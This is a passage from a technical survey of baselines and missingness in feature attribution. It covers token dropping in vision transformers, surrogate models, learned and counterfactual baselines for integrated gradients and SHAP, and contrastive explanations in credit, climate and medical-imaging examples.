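Jain and colleagues found that the ViT showed much less bias than the ResNet even when patches were blacked out for both networks, and that dropping the ViT's tokens instead reduced its bias further. Much of the difference between the networks therefore comes from their design or training rather than from how the patches were removed.

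### Larger gaps and newer transformers

In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion about transformers without special training. They hid patches by attention masking, which sets a token's attention score to a large negative number. This gives the token practically zero weight in every average, as if it had been dropped from the input.

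Covert and colleagues removed random patches from images and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from those for the full image. Some movement is unavoidable, because a model with less information should be less certain, but that amount is the same for every removal method. Most methods did well with less than 25% of the patches missing. Beyond that, predictions drifted under every method without extra training, including attention masking. Networks fine-tuned by Covert and colleagues on images with missing patches did best at every level of removal.

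The difference from Jain and colleagues' result may come partly from the measure, since probabilities can change a lot without changing the top class. But Covert and colleagues report similar results for accuracy, and they also used different datasets, including X-rays. Their result matters especially for Shapley values, which average over random orders of adding patches. A patch is equally likely to come at any position in the order, so about three quarters of the groups in the calculation lack more than 25% of the patches.

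Later papers often treat it as settled that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) cites Jain and colleagues for this claim. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) builds an explanation method that repeatedly discards the token whose loss lowers the model's confidence most. If Covert and colleagues are right, the method's first few choices are more trustworthy than its later ones.

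A model can accept a missing value and still handle it badly. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* describes a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, then switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. The paper also tested attention masks of the kind that Jain and colleagues recommend, and often found them less effective than a simple correction to the model's outputs. On two of three medical tables, XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees and accepts blank entries, showed more bias when missing values were left blank than when they were replaced with averages.

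The paper measures bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on damaged and on intact inputs:

bias = KL( class frequencies on damaged inputs ‖ class frequencies on intact inputs )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. This measure can penalise sensible behaviour. Suppose 60% of scans show a tumour and black patches cover every scan completely. The best guess is "tumour" every time, so the frequencies change from 60% and 40% to 100% and 0%, and the bias is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. A model that guessed "tumour" at random 60% of the time would score zero.

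Token dropping is also complicated because a token may hold information about more than its own patch. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) cites earlier findings that vision transformers can reuse background tokens as registers, which store information about the whole picture. The token for a patch of empty sky may then hold information about the goldfinch. *LibraGrad* (2024) treats this as a reason to drop tokens, because blacking out a patch would leave its token available for storage. But if dropping the sky token changes the prediction, the user can't tell whether the model used the sky as evidence or the token as storage.

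Some newer models have register tokens. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) excludes these from its removal test, along with the token that collects information for the final classification, because masking them greatly reduces performance. The choice of replacement value also matters inside the network. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that setting registers to zero exaggerates how much DINO models depend on what the registers contain.

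In models that answer questions about pictures, absence has to be defined for both words and image patches. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compares six ways to remove tokens from one such model, Qwen3-VL-4B: attention masking, a learned padding token, average embeddings, and tokens taken from a black, grey or blurred copy of the picture. It favors attention masking because the other methods replace the evidence with a different signal. However, these models usually process the picture in a separate vision network first, where patches exchange information. If the mask applies only after that stage, the visible tokens may still contain information from the hidden patches.

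### Training a model to handle gaps

Covert and colleagues' fine-tuned network is an example of a surrogate, a second model that learns to reproduce the first model's outputs from partial inputs. They start with a copy of the original classifier f, hide a random set of patches in each training picture, and adjust the copy g to minimise

average of KL( f(x) ‖ g(x_S) ) over pictures x and sets S of visible patches

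The target is the original model's prediction for the full picture, so the surrogate learns what f would probably have predicted if it had seen everything. With unlimited data and perfect training, the result is

g(x_S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

This is the conditional average from the previous section, which Frye and colleagues also estimated with a network of this kind.

How a patch was marked as missing made little difference. Covert and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on pictures with the missing patches set to zero, and these networks did about as well as the ones with attention masks. After such training, zero works as a code for "missing", much like a dedicated mask token in a language model. Jain and colleagues' retrained ResNet suggests that a convolutional network can learn a similar code from black patches.

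Whether the result still explains the original model depends on which model processes the partial inputs:

| Approach | Model that processes the partial input | Relation to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Token dropping | The original | The same model, though its training may have included no gaps |
| Training with gaps from the start | The original | The same model, but this is only possible if its developers planned for it |
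| Surrogate | A fine-tuned copy | The copy learns to match the original's outputs |
| Separate models | A new model for each set of features | The models share only the training data |
| Output correction | The original plus a small extra layer | The original's internal processing stays the same |

Separate models have the weakest link to the original, and 20 features would already require more than a million of them.

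Surrogates are harder to judge. An ideal surrogate outputs the conditional average, which depends only on the original model and the data. But conditional averaging can give credit to the thistle under a goldfinch even if the original model uses only the bird. When a mask hides the bird, the surrogate learns to predict "goldfinch" from the thistle. Better training would make this worse, since an ideal surrogate uses every such clue.

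Jain and colleagues similarly object to retraining because a finding about the retrained model may not hold for the original. A model whose developers trained it on inputs with gaps from the start avoids this objection. If such a model uses the thistle when the bird is hidden, that is how the deployed model behaves. A user may still object that nobody will show it photographs with holes, so its behaviour on them is weak evidence of why it recognised a goldfinch in an intact one.

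*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* makes a much smaller change. Its method, MCal, keeps the original network fixed and adjusts only the class scores z that come out of it:

R(z) = Wz + b

MCal fits the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction for a damaged input matches the original prediction for the intact one. The fitting problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and with two classes it has only six parameters. The paper recommends a separate correction for each proportion of missing features, since the bias grows as more features are missing. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, although retraining did best on brain scans. LIME and SHAP feature rankings for the corrected brain-scan model also scored better on a test of whether the top-ranked features alone preserve the prediction.

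These results suggest that much of the bias is a systematic shift in the outputs, which a user can correct without changing the network. But the correction uses only the class scores, so if black patches stop the network from detecting the tumour at all, adjusting those scores can't recover it. MCal also has the same training target as a surrogate, so it too learns to predict the output for the full image. With 1,000 classes it has about a million parameters to fit, and the paper warns of overfitting.

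### A baseline that switches patterns off

*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) keeps fixed baseline values but chooses them based on the model's behaviour. It describes a network's output as a sum of effects from causal patterns, which are groups of features that have an effect only when all their members are present. For example, a forehead, eyes and a beak might together add to the score for "bird".

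If the forehead is absent, this whole effect should disappear. If the baseline only blurs the forehead, part of the effect remains and looks like a separate pattern of the eyes and beak. A black fill can instead create a dark line that triggers a new pattern. Ren and colleagues therefore look for a baseline that removes the existing patterns without creating new ones.

To measure a pattern's effect, they use the Harsanyi dividend from game theory:

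U(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here v(T) is the output when the features in T have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. For two features, the formula gives v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), which is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value splits each pattern's effect equally among its members.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the effect of a bad baseline with the function w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the input (3, 4), where the output is w. With the baseline (2, 3), setting either feature to its baseline value makes the output zero, so the only pattern is {1, 2}, with effect w, and each feature gets a Shapley value of w/2. With the baseline (1, 1), the same function appears to have four patterns: 2w for the empty set, −4w for x₁, −3w for x₂ and 6w for the pair. The Shapley values become −w for x₁ and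 0 for x₂. In general, m wrong baseline values can make a single pattern of this kind look like up to 2ᵐ patterns.

They therefore define the best baseline as the one that leaves the fewest patterns with noticeable effects, counted over all the inputs of interest. Any function splits exactly into such patterns under any baseline, so an exact fit is no evidence that a baseline is right. Their empirical claim is that real networks usually need fewer than 100 patterns with noticeable effects.

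For the two-pixel edge detector, (1 − x₁) · x₂, this definition selects the baseline (1, 0), the same reversed edge as the maximum-distance baseline. For the input (0, 1) alone, the black and white baselines each leave one pattern and so tie. Over all four pictures made of black and white pixels, these baselines each leave three patterns in total, while (1, 0) leaves only one. The baseline (1, 0) switches the detector off as cleanly as possible, but a person would hardly call it an empty picture. Ren and colleagues would accept this, since they hold that a baseline need not look reasonable to people.

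Counting all the patterns is infeasible for an image because their number doubles with every feature. Ren and colleagues use the fact that wrong baselines tend to split large patterns into many small ones. They start from a baseline of zero or average values and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce the effect of adding a feature when few others are present (up to 20% of the features for images).

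This shortcut also penalises features whose effects don't depend on other features. In a linear model, a feature's effect is its coefficient times its distance from the baseline, so the total penalty over the data is smallest when the baseline is the feature's median value. For the credit model that adds 2 points per year in a job, the learned baseline would be the applicants' median number of years. That may be a reasonable comparison, but it depends more on the applicants than on the model.

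To test existing baselines, Ren and colleagues measured the strength of the patterns in masked pictures relative to that in the originals, after subtracting the level that random noise produces. A lower value means a better baseline. They used 20 pictures from MNIST and 20 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

| Replacement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
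| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional averaging | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline did best on both datasets, as expected of a method designed to reduce these patterns. The average value was second best for digits but worst for photographs, so no simple fill suited both.

Ren and colleagues also generated 100 functions with known best baselines of 0 or 1, and their method found about 98% of the baselines. They counted a learned value as correct if it was closer to the right number than to the wrong one, so guessing would have scored about half. On another set of artificial functions, the learned baselines gave the correct Shapley value for every feature, compared with 83% for a zero baseline and 66% for conditional averaging. But the "correct" values came from the same principle of fewest patterns, so someone who defines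 absence as not knowing a feature's value would not accept them.

Ren and colleagues also ran a test on photographs and digits with small adversarial changes. They started the baseline at the altered picture and checked whether learning moved it back towards the original. The distance to the original fell from 2.33 to 0.43 for one digit network, but only from 1.19 to 1.11 for the CIFAR-10 network. They acknowledge that there is usually no way to determine the true baseline for a real image, which is why the clearest results come from formulas.

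### Half a token

Integrated gradients (IG) can use a learned baseline directly, because the baseline is an ordinary input. But Ren and colleagues check only combinations in which each feature has either its actual value or its baseline value. IG evaluates the network along the whole path between those values, where the network may respond to patterns the check did not cover. Mask-trained models have the same limitation. A network may have learned that a black patch means "missing", but it will still process a patch at 30% brightness as a dim patch.

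Token dropping fits IG even less well, since a token is either in the set or out of it, with no gradient between the two. Jain and colleagues had this problem with Fong and Vedaldi's method, which adjusts a mask through fractional values. They could run it only on the ResNet with black pixels, where its explanations did no better than random ones in the ablation test.

*Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) avoids the obstacle by moving the path inside the network. Its Integrated CDAM method follows a straight line from a vector of zeros for each token to the tokens that enter the last transformer block. The block can process every point on this line, so gradients exist throughout. IG's axioms still hold, but for these late tokens instead of the pixels. Earlier blocks have already mixed information from other patches into each token, so a high score for a background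 token may reflect something elsewhere in the picture.

A zero token also differs from a dropped one. Attention gives each token a weight proportional to eˢ, where s is the token's score. A token of zeros can have a score of 0, which gives e⁰ = 1, so it still takes attention from the others, while a dropped token takes none. Where the path enters the block also matters, because most vision transformers rescale each token to a standard size before attention. If the path runs before this step, the attention layer receives almost the same token at 30% strength as at full strength, and nearly all the change happens close to zero.

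The attention formula allows a closer match to token dropping. If we multiply each token's eˢ by a number a, then a = 0 drops the token, a = 1 leaves it unchanged, and the values in between form a continuous path. IG along this path would give each patch one score, and the scores would add up to the difference between the output with all patches and the output with none. But saturation would return. If all tokens have equal scores and only the token that collects information for the classification stays at full weight, 196 patches with a = 0.1 already receive 95% of the attention. Most of the credit would therefore come from the first tenth of the path, where the network processes tokens with reduced weights, unlike any in its training.

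Users of IG on recent models still mix these definitions. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies IG to models that process text and pictures together. Its baseline replaces the user's words with a padding token, which normally fills out short inputs, and the picture with a black image. The path has only eight steps, well below the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary. Models usually treat padding as absent because the attention mask excludes it. Here the mask is unchanged from the original input, so the model processes the padding as if it were text.

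## Absence as a chosen comparison

Under all the definitions so far, the baseline is an input from which something is missing, whether signal, detail, knowledge of a value or a pattern in the network. Some researchers think the choice of baseline should start from the user's question instead. For example, "Why did the bank reject this application?" has no complete answer until someone says which other application to compare it with. On this view, the baseline has to be the comparison the user has in mind, and it doesn't have to be empty.

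The idea of absence as a chosen comparison comes from research on how people explain things to each other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that social scientists have found people rarely explain an event on its own. They explain why it happened instead of some other event, so a "contrastive explanation" answers the question "Why P rather than Q?" Integrated gradients (IG) fits this form well. P is the model's output for the input, Q is its output at the baseline, and completeness makes the scores add up to the difference.

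On this reading, both results for the two-pixel edge detector are correct. A black picture differs from the input only in the right pixel, so that pixel explains why the detector responds to the input and not to a black picture. A white picture differs only in the left pixel, which then receives all the attribution. The results seem to conflict only when the question leaves out which picture the input is compared with.

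### Choosing whom to compare with

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, make choosing the references for comparison the first step of every explanation. In their example, software gives a student's essay a B+, and the useful comparison is with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay. After the user picks the references, the method computes Shapley scores against each one separately and then summarises them.

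Merrick and Taly tried this on a model that predicts whether LendingClub borrowers will default. The model gave one high-income applicant a default risk of 0.28, too high for a lender that accepts only 15% of applications. Compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts scored 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00. But the lender would also have rejected most of those applicants, so this comparison shows little about what a successful application looks like. Compared with accepted applicants only, recent accounts scored 0.11, credit score and income 0.02 each, and debt-to-income ratio 0.03. Someone who saw only the first comparison would conclude that these last three features played no part in the rejection.

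A badly chosen reference can dominate the result. Merrick and Taly used a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 and explained its low prediction for a well-educated person. When they drew reference values evenly from each feature's whole range, capital gains scored −0.79 and every other feature scored close to zero. This happened because most of the references had capital gains, while the person, like over 90% of the people in the data, had none.

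Averaging over references can also hide an important feature. When a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour, the hour of day had an average score of only 3, yet it had the largest score of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Its scores were positive against some references and negative against others, so they nearly cancelled out.

For explaining a loan denial, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that shares the applicant's values for features that nobody can change, such as age, and differs in the rest, such as whether the applicant finished high school. The shared features score zero, so all the credit goes to features the applicant can change. They admit that choosing such a baseline and interpreting the scores takes extra thought, and that sometimes no single baseline is compelling, in which case they average over random ones.

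This baseline correctly answers the applicant's question about what to change. It cannot detect age discrimination, because it has the same age as the applicant, so age scores zero even if the model rejects everyone over 60. A regulator checking for such discrimination needs a baseline that differs in age.

### Four questions about one climate map

In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) use climate data to show how much the question matters. They trained a small network on simulated maps of yearly temperature, each with 10,512 pixels. Given the map from one simulation, the network had to predict that year's global temperature averaged over 80 simulations. Natural swings such as El Niño largely cancel out in that average, so the network had to pick out the warming caused by outside influences such as greenhouse gases.

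For one simulated map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this number against four baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Sum of scores | Where the large scores fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0 °C | 15.4 | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
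| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

An all-zero baseline compares the world with one at freezing point, and the heat stored in the tropics and subtropics explains the difference. The Himalayas hardly matter in that comparison, but they matter a lot in explaining why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century. In the comparison with 2025, the heatmap did not highlight the simulated year's strong El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore such swings.

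Mamalakis and colleagues ran each analysis with both IG and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley scores for neural networks. With the same baseline, the two methods gave almost identical maps. The choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice of method, although this network was small and its task close to linear. They also found that geoscience papers typically did not mention the baseline.

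Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, recommend that researchers derive the baseline from the scientific question and report it with every attribution. For a weather forecast, the baseline could be the usual conditions for that day of the year, a reference forecast or another run of the same model. They warn that some convenient baselines describe no possible weather. An average over many states may never occur as a state itself, and the simple chaotic system they use for testing never reaches the all-zero state.

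Mamalakis and colleagues limit their advice to models that predict a quantity. They think a classifier needs only one uninformative baseline, because its classes already supply the alternatives.

### Why an apple and not an orange?

Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, reached the opposite conclusion about classifiers. If a network sorts pictures into apples, oranges and bananas, roundness is a good reason to choose apple over banana but a bad reason to choose apple over orange. The paper uses "one-vs-one" for an explanation of why the network chose a class over one other specific class.

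The obvious way to explain why a model chose apple over orange is to keep the black baseline and explain the apple score minus the orange score, but this will probably give nearly the same heatmap whichever rival the user names. Because IG is linear, the result is the apple heatmap minus the orange heatmap. As a picture of an apple fades in from black, the orange score is likely to stay near zero, so the orange heatmap is almost empty and subtracting it changes very little.

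Shih and colleagues put the rival into the baseline instead. Their ideal baseline is the realistic member of the rival class that is closest to the input. As nobody can search through all realistic pictures, they look for the picture x' that minimises

‖x − x'‖ − log R(x') − log S_t(x')

The first term is the distance between x' and the input x. R(x') is the probability that x' is a realistic picture, and S_t(x') is the probability that the classifier gives to the rival class t. The sum is large if x' is far from x, unlikely to be realistic, or given a low probability of class t by the classifier.

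They find such pictures with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They start from StarGAN, which turns a picture of one class into a picture of another. They replace the part that judges the class with the classifier they want to explain, and add a penalty for differing from the input. Without the penalty, a red digit could come back as a green one, and the heatmap would then attribute importance to the colour.

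To explain why a digit is a 0 and not a 6, the method generates a baseline 6 that keeps the C-shaped stroke both digits share. It erases the top right of the 0 and closes the lower loop, so the scores are highest in those two places. The nearest real 6 in the training data usually differs from the 0 in many other ways. For photographs of house numbers, the average distance from the input was 3.42 for the generated baselines and 5.94 for the nearest training example.

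Shih and colleagues also used composite images, made by pasting a pizza or a stop sign onto a bedroom or a bamboo forest, so they knew where any two classes differed. For each pair of classes, they divided the average attribution score in the part the classes share by the average in the part that differs, so a lower ratio is better. Overall, IG's ratio was 1.591 with a zero baseline and 0.747 with GANMEX. When only the background differed, however, the ratio with GANMEX was still 1.027, so the shared object got slightly more credit per pixel than the background that distinguished the classes.

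On two other measures, which change one pixel at a time, expected gradients with baselines from the rival class beat IG with GANMEX on all three datasets. On handwritten digits, for example, expected gradients scored 0.407 on one of these measures, called faithfulness, and IG with GANMEX scored 0.280.

Shih and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps made with generated baselines depend on the classifier they are supposed to explain. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which should degrade any heatmap that explains the classifier. GANMEX's heatmaps did degrade. Heatmaps from a similar generator trained without the classifier barely changed, although its baselines looked much like GANMEX's. Those heatmaps showed how a 0 differs from a 6, regardless of what the classifier had learned.

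### Basic and semantic missingness

In medicine, hardly anyone would dispute using the healthy class as the rival class. Geiger and colleagues study manometry, which records pressure along the gullet during a swallow. The usual baselines seem especially unsuitable there because some disorders involve an absence of normal pressure, so a map of zeros may look more like severe disease than like missing information.

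They separate two definitions. A baseline x' has basic missingness for class y if the model's output for that class is near neutral:

f_y(x') ≈ 0

It has semantic missingness if it also satisfies two further conditions:

f_y(x') ≈ 0, x' ∈ M, and ‖x' − x‖₂ is small

M is the data manifold, the region of input space where realistic inputs lie. ‖x' − x‖₂ is the ordinary distance between the two images. A baseline that meets all three conditions is a counterfactual baseline, here the same patient's scan without the disease.

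Dropping any one condition would allow an unsuitable baseline. A black image may produce a neutral output, but it is not a plausible scan. A healthy stranger's scan is realistic but differs from the patient's in every rib. A scan with a tiny adversarial change can be very close to the original and score as healthy even though any doctor could still see the tumour, so only the realism condition excludes it.

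However, the conditions are hard to apply as a test. Geiger and colleagues give no threshold for "small", and no procedure exists for deciding whether an image belongs to M. A user can rank one baseline above another if the first does better on every condition, but the definition gives no way to decide whether a baseline is good enough, or whether to prefer a more realistic image or a closer one.

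### What the two propositions prove

The theory starts from an ideal image, the perfect counterfactual CF*. It has a neutral prediction and differs from the input only in a minimal set S of pixels that cause the input's prediction. In a scan, these are meant to be the diseased pixels.

By the first proposition, with CF* as the baseline, every pixel outside S scores zero, and the scores inside S add up to f(x) − f(CF*). This follows because pixels outside S are the same in x and CF*, so IG gives them zero, and by completeness the scores inside S must add up to the whole difference.

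This proof doesn't require the baseline to be realistic. The same guarantee would hold for painting the lesion black if that also gave a neutral prediction. A classifier can also depend on a pixel that gets a score of zero. Suppose a classifier responds only when an X-ray contains both a lesion, x₁, and a hospital's label in the corner, x₂, so that f = x₁ · x₂. The input is (1, 1), and the baseline is a healthy version with the same label, (0, 1), where the output is 0. IG gives the lesion 1 and the label 0. These scores correctly explain why the output differs from that for a healthy scan from the same hospital, but they don't show that the classifier depends on the label. With the baseline (0, 0), the lesion and the label would each get 0.5.

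The second proposition covers imperfect counterfactuals. For any baseline b,

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; CF*)‖₂ ≤ C × ‖b − CF*‖₂, where C = (L/2) × ‖x − CF*‖₂ + G

L limits how quickly the gradient can change from one image to another, and G is the largest gradient along the paths. Moving the baseline changes the blended images at which IG computes gradients, which gives the bound its L term. It also changes how far each pixel travels, which gives the G term. The proof doesn't cover ReLU networks because their gradients jump, so no finite L exists.

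This bound limits the worst case, but a closer baseline may not give a better map. In the example with the label, the baseline (0.5, 1) is 0.5 away from the perfect counterfactual, and its scores are off by 0.5. The baseline (0, 0.4) is further away, at 0.6, but its scores are off by only 0.42. The bound also uses the distance to CF*, which nobody can measure on a real scan, while the definition of semantic missingness uses the distance to the input.

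Geiger and colleagues checked the tendency on scans where they knew the answer. They implanted a tumour-shaped object in half of their healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect it, so the original of each altered scan was an exact counterfactual. As they moved the baseline from the original scan through their generated versions to all zeros, the heatmaps overlapped less and less with the implanted object.

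### Two ways to make a healthy scan

For real patients they tried two generators. The variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses a scan into a short code z and a decoder D that rebuilds the scan from it. Starting from the patient's code, the method looks for the code that minimises

classification loss for "healthy" at D(z) + λ × ‖x − D(z)‖²

The classifier supplies the first term, so each step raises the classifier's probability that the decoded scan is healthy. The second term is meant to keep the scan close to the original, but Geiger and colleagues set λ to 0 in their experiments. They reason that the search starts near the original and stops as soon as that probability reaches 99%, or after 50 steps. Closeness, one of the three conditions in their definition, therefore depends on where the search starts and when it stops.

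The stopping rule also fits poorly with the idea of a neutral output. Izzo and colleagues would call an output of 50% neutral, which in a two-class model means that the raw scores for "healthy" and "diseased" are equal. At 99% certainty, they are 4.6 apart. The VAE's baseline can be used to explain why the scan looks diseased rather than clearly healthy, which is a reasonable question but different from why the output is not neutral.

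The diffusion model works without the classifier. It adds noise to the scan, enough to blur the disease but not the patient's anatomy, and then removes the noise in steps. At each step it predicts the noise twice, once with the label "healthy" and once with no label, and exaggerates the difference:

noise estimate = ε(no label) + s × [ε(healthy) − ε(no label)]

Here ε is the model's prediction and s sets how strongly the model steers towards health. Geiger and colleagues used s = 15 for manometry and 7 for the other scans. They also pulled weakly changed areas back towards the original, leaving only the stronger changes.

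### Results on three kinds of scan

The tests used 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays with a collapsed lung, and 277 brain scans with tumours, each with an outline of the diseased region. Geiger and colleagues measured the share of the total attribution that fell outside the outline, where lower is better. They also computed PR-AUC, which treats the heatmap as a detector of diseased pixels and equals 1 when detection is perfect.

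| Baseline | Manometry: outside | PR-AUC | Chest X-ray: outside | PR-AUC | Brain MRI: outside | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Ones | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Blurred | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Expected gradients | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Diffusion counterfactual | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
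| VAE counterfactual | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The gain is clearest on manometry, where the VAE lowered the share of attribution outside the outline from 0.85 to a still high 0.72 and raised PR-AUC from 0.19 to 0.32. On chest X-rays, a plain white image matched the best counterfactual on PR-AUC, and a blurred copy beat the VAE on both measures. White may do well there because a collapsed lung appears dark, and dark areas differ most from white.

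Poor counterfactuals probably explain part of the weak chest result. Geiger and colleagues measured the distance between groups of scans using features extracted by the classifier. For brain scans, the distance to real healthy scans was 1,240 for the diseased scans and 291 for the counterfactuals, the "healthy" versions generated by a VAE. For chest X-rays, the distance fell only from 414 to 388.

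In the manometry results, a baseline of ones did worse than zeros on both measures, which is also hard to reconcile with the objection to zeros. If zeros fail because they match the missing pressure, ones should do better, since they differ most from the input where pressure is absent.

A simpler alternative is to use real healthy scans from other people. Averaging integrated gradients over 50 of these scans left 82% of the attribution outside the outline on manometry, 92% on chest X-rays and 74% on brain scans, so most of the benefit came from matching the individual patient.

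### Does the outline show what the classifier used?

The VAE could be criticized as circular because it changes whatever moves the classifier's output, and IG then scores those changes by how much they move the same output. Geiger and colleagues reply that the diffusion model never uses the classifier, yet its baselines also outperform all-zero baselines on all three kinds of scan.

The reply shows that the gains don't depend on the loop, but it raises the problem that Shih and colleagues found with their independent generator. A diffusion baseline is the same whichever classifier the user wants to explain. The diffusion model has learned from diagnoses how healthy and diseased scans differ, so it mostly alters diseased tissue. On brain scans, its average change per pixel was 5.4 times as large inside the outline as outside. IG multiplies each pixel's score by the change at that pixel, so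 the heatmap will tend to highlight the area inside the outline even if the classifier relies heavily on something else.

This seems to be only part of the explanation. When Geiger and colleagues used the difference between the scan and its diffusion counterfactual as the heatmap, without gradients, 0.90 of the heatmap's total fell outside the tumour outline on brain scans, compared with 0.60 for IG. The classifier's gradients evidently contribute much to locating the tumour.

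An outline records where a doctor sees disease, but the classifier may rely on other pixels. Geiger and colleagues tested this by taking the heatmap from the zero baseline and erasing every score outside the outline, which left no false attributions by their standard. They then ran ablation tests, replacing the top-ranked pixels and measuring the classifier's confidence, which should fall quickly if the outlined pixels drive the prediction. The restricted map did not perform well on any of the three datasets, and the results varied with the replacement value.

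They offer two explanations and cannot separate them. The replaced pixels may have produced unnatural scans that disrupted the classifier, which is a general weakness of ablation tests, or the classifier may use information outside the outline. They conclude that ablation tests do not measure whether a heatmap is medically meaningful, which is what they want to know. But if the classifier does use information outside the outline, their own overlap scores are flawed too, because a heatmap that stays inside would omit some of the information the classifier uses. The experiments show that counterfactual baselines produce maps closer to a doctor's view of the disease, but not whether those maps better reflect how the classifier reaches its output.

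### Is the choice arbitrary?

An attribution is not arbitrary once the user has settled on a comparison. In the simple credit model, an applicant's years in a job were worth 10 points or 2, depending on which other applicant they were compared with, so naming that applicant determines which number applies. A sceptic may still object that, if every baseline corresponds to a legitimate question, users who have not settled on a question can choose one that gives them the heatmap they want.

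The choice of baseline is a greater concern when the person making it has something to hide. A lender could compare every rejected applicant with an accepted one of the same age, and age would never appear in an explanation. Merrick and Taly hold that the person receiving the explanation should choose the references. Higgs and colleagues advise always reporting the baseline, which would at least reveal the matching.

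Even a clear question can leave the baseline open. For "Why does this scan look diseased and not healthy?", the two generators produced different healthy scans for comparison, and their PR-AUC scores on manometry were 0.32 and 0.23. Merrick and Taly suggest grouping references that lead to similar scores and reporting each group. In their income model, education scored −0.01 on average over all references, but −0.47 in one group containing about 2% of them. Grouping helps with a table of five features, but a user with one photograph would get several heatmaps instead of one.

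People who ask why a network classified an ordinary photograph as a goldfinch often don't specify an alternative, and a classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 others. Shih and colleagues leave open how to use their method when the user wants to know why the network chose one class over all the others. Doctors broadly agree that the alternative to a diseased scan is a healthy one, but the alternative to a goldfinch could be a canary or an empty branch, and each would produce a different heatmap.

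## Should a feature equal to its missing value get zero credit?

Any comparison leaves out what the two inputs have in common. Sundararajan and Najmi use this deliberately to give zero credit to features that a loan applicant cannot change, such as age. Zero credit is harder to accept when the baseline stands for absence. *XRAI* (2019) shows an example in which integrated gradients (IG) is applied to a photograph of a black beetle with a black baseline. The bright background scores highly, while the centre of the beetle gets no credit. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault or part of what "missing" means.

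### What the missingness axiom requires

Lundberg and Lee based SHAP on three axioms, one of which is a rule about missing features. They describe an input by a list of markers, where sᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. A mapping, h, turns any list of markers into an input the model can process. The explanation is the sum φ₀ + Σ φᵢsᵢ, where φᵢ is the score of feature i.

- Local accuracy: for the actual input, this sum equals f(x).
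- Missingness: sᵢ = 0 ⇒ φᵢ = 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that feature i contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, then φᵢ does not fall.

The missingness axiom only rules out arbitrary scores for missing features. Local accuracy would hold whatever score a missing feature had, because the sum multiplies that score by 0. The axiom places no condition on h, which defines absence. Lundberg and Lee note that six earlier methods all satisfy the axiom, although LIME replaces a missing image region with an average of neighbouring pixels, DeepLIFT uses a reference value that the user picks, and a third method uses zero. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) lists the missingness property and the use of conditional averaging to represent missing features as separate requirements.

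*A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) uses the name "missingness" for a different rule, which says that a feature scores zero if adding it to every group of present features leaves the output unchanged. The beetle's black pixels are present in the photograph, so their markers are 1 and Lundberg and Lee's axiom doesn't apply to them. But if h replaces missing pixels with black, marking a black pixel as present or as missing produces the same picture. Adding the pixel then never changes the output, so its score is zero under the 2022 rule.

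### Three axioms do not single out the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee claimed that only the Shapley value satisfies their three axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with the function x₁ · x₂ · x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1). Each feature independently equals 1 with a small probability ε and 0 otherwise, and the method averages over the features it treats as unknown. The average output is ε³ when no features are known, and it rises to ε², then ε, then 1 as they become known one by one.

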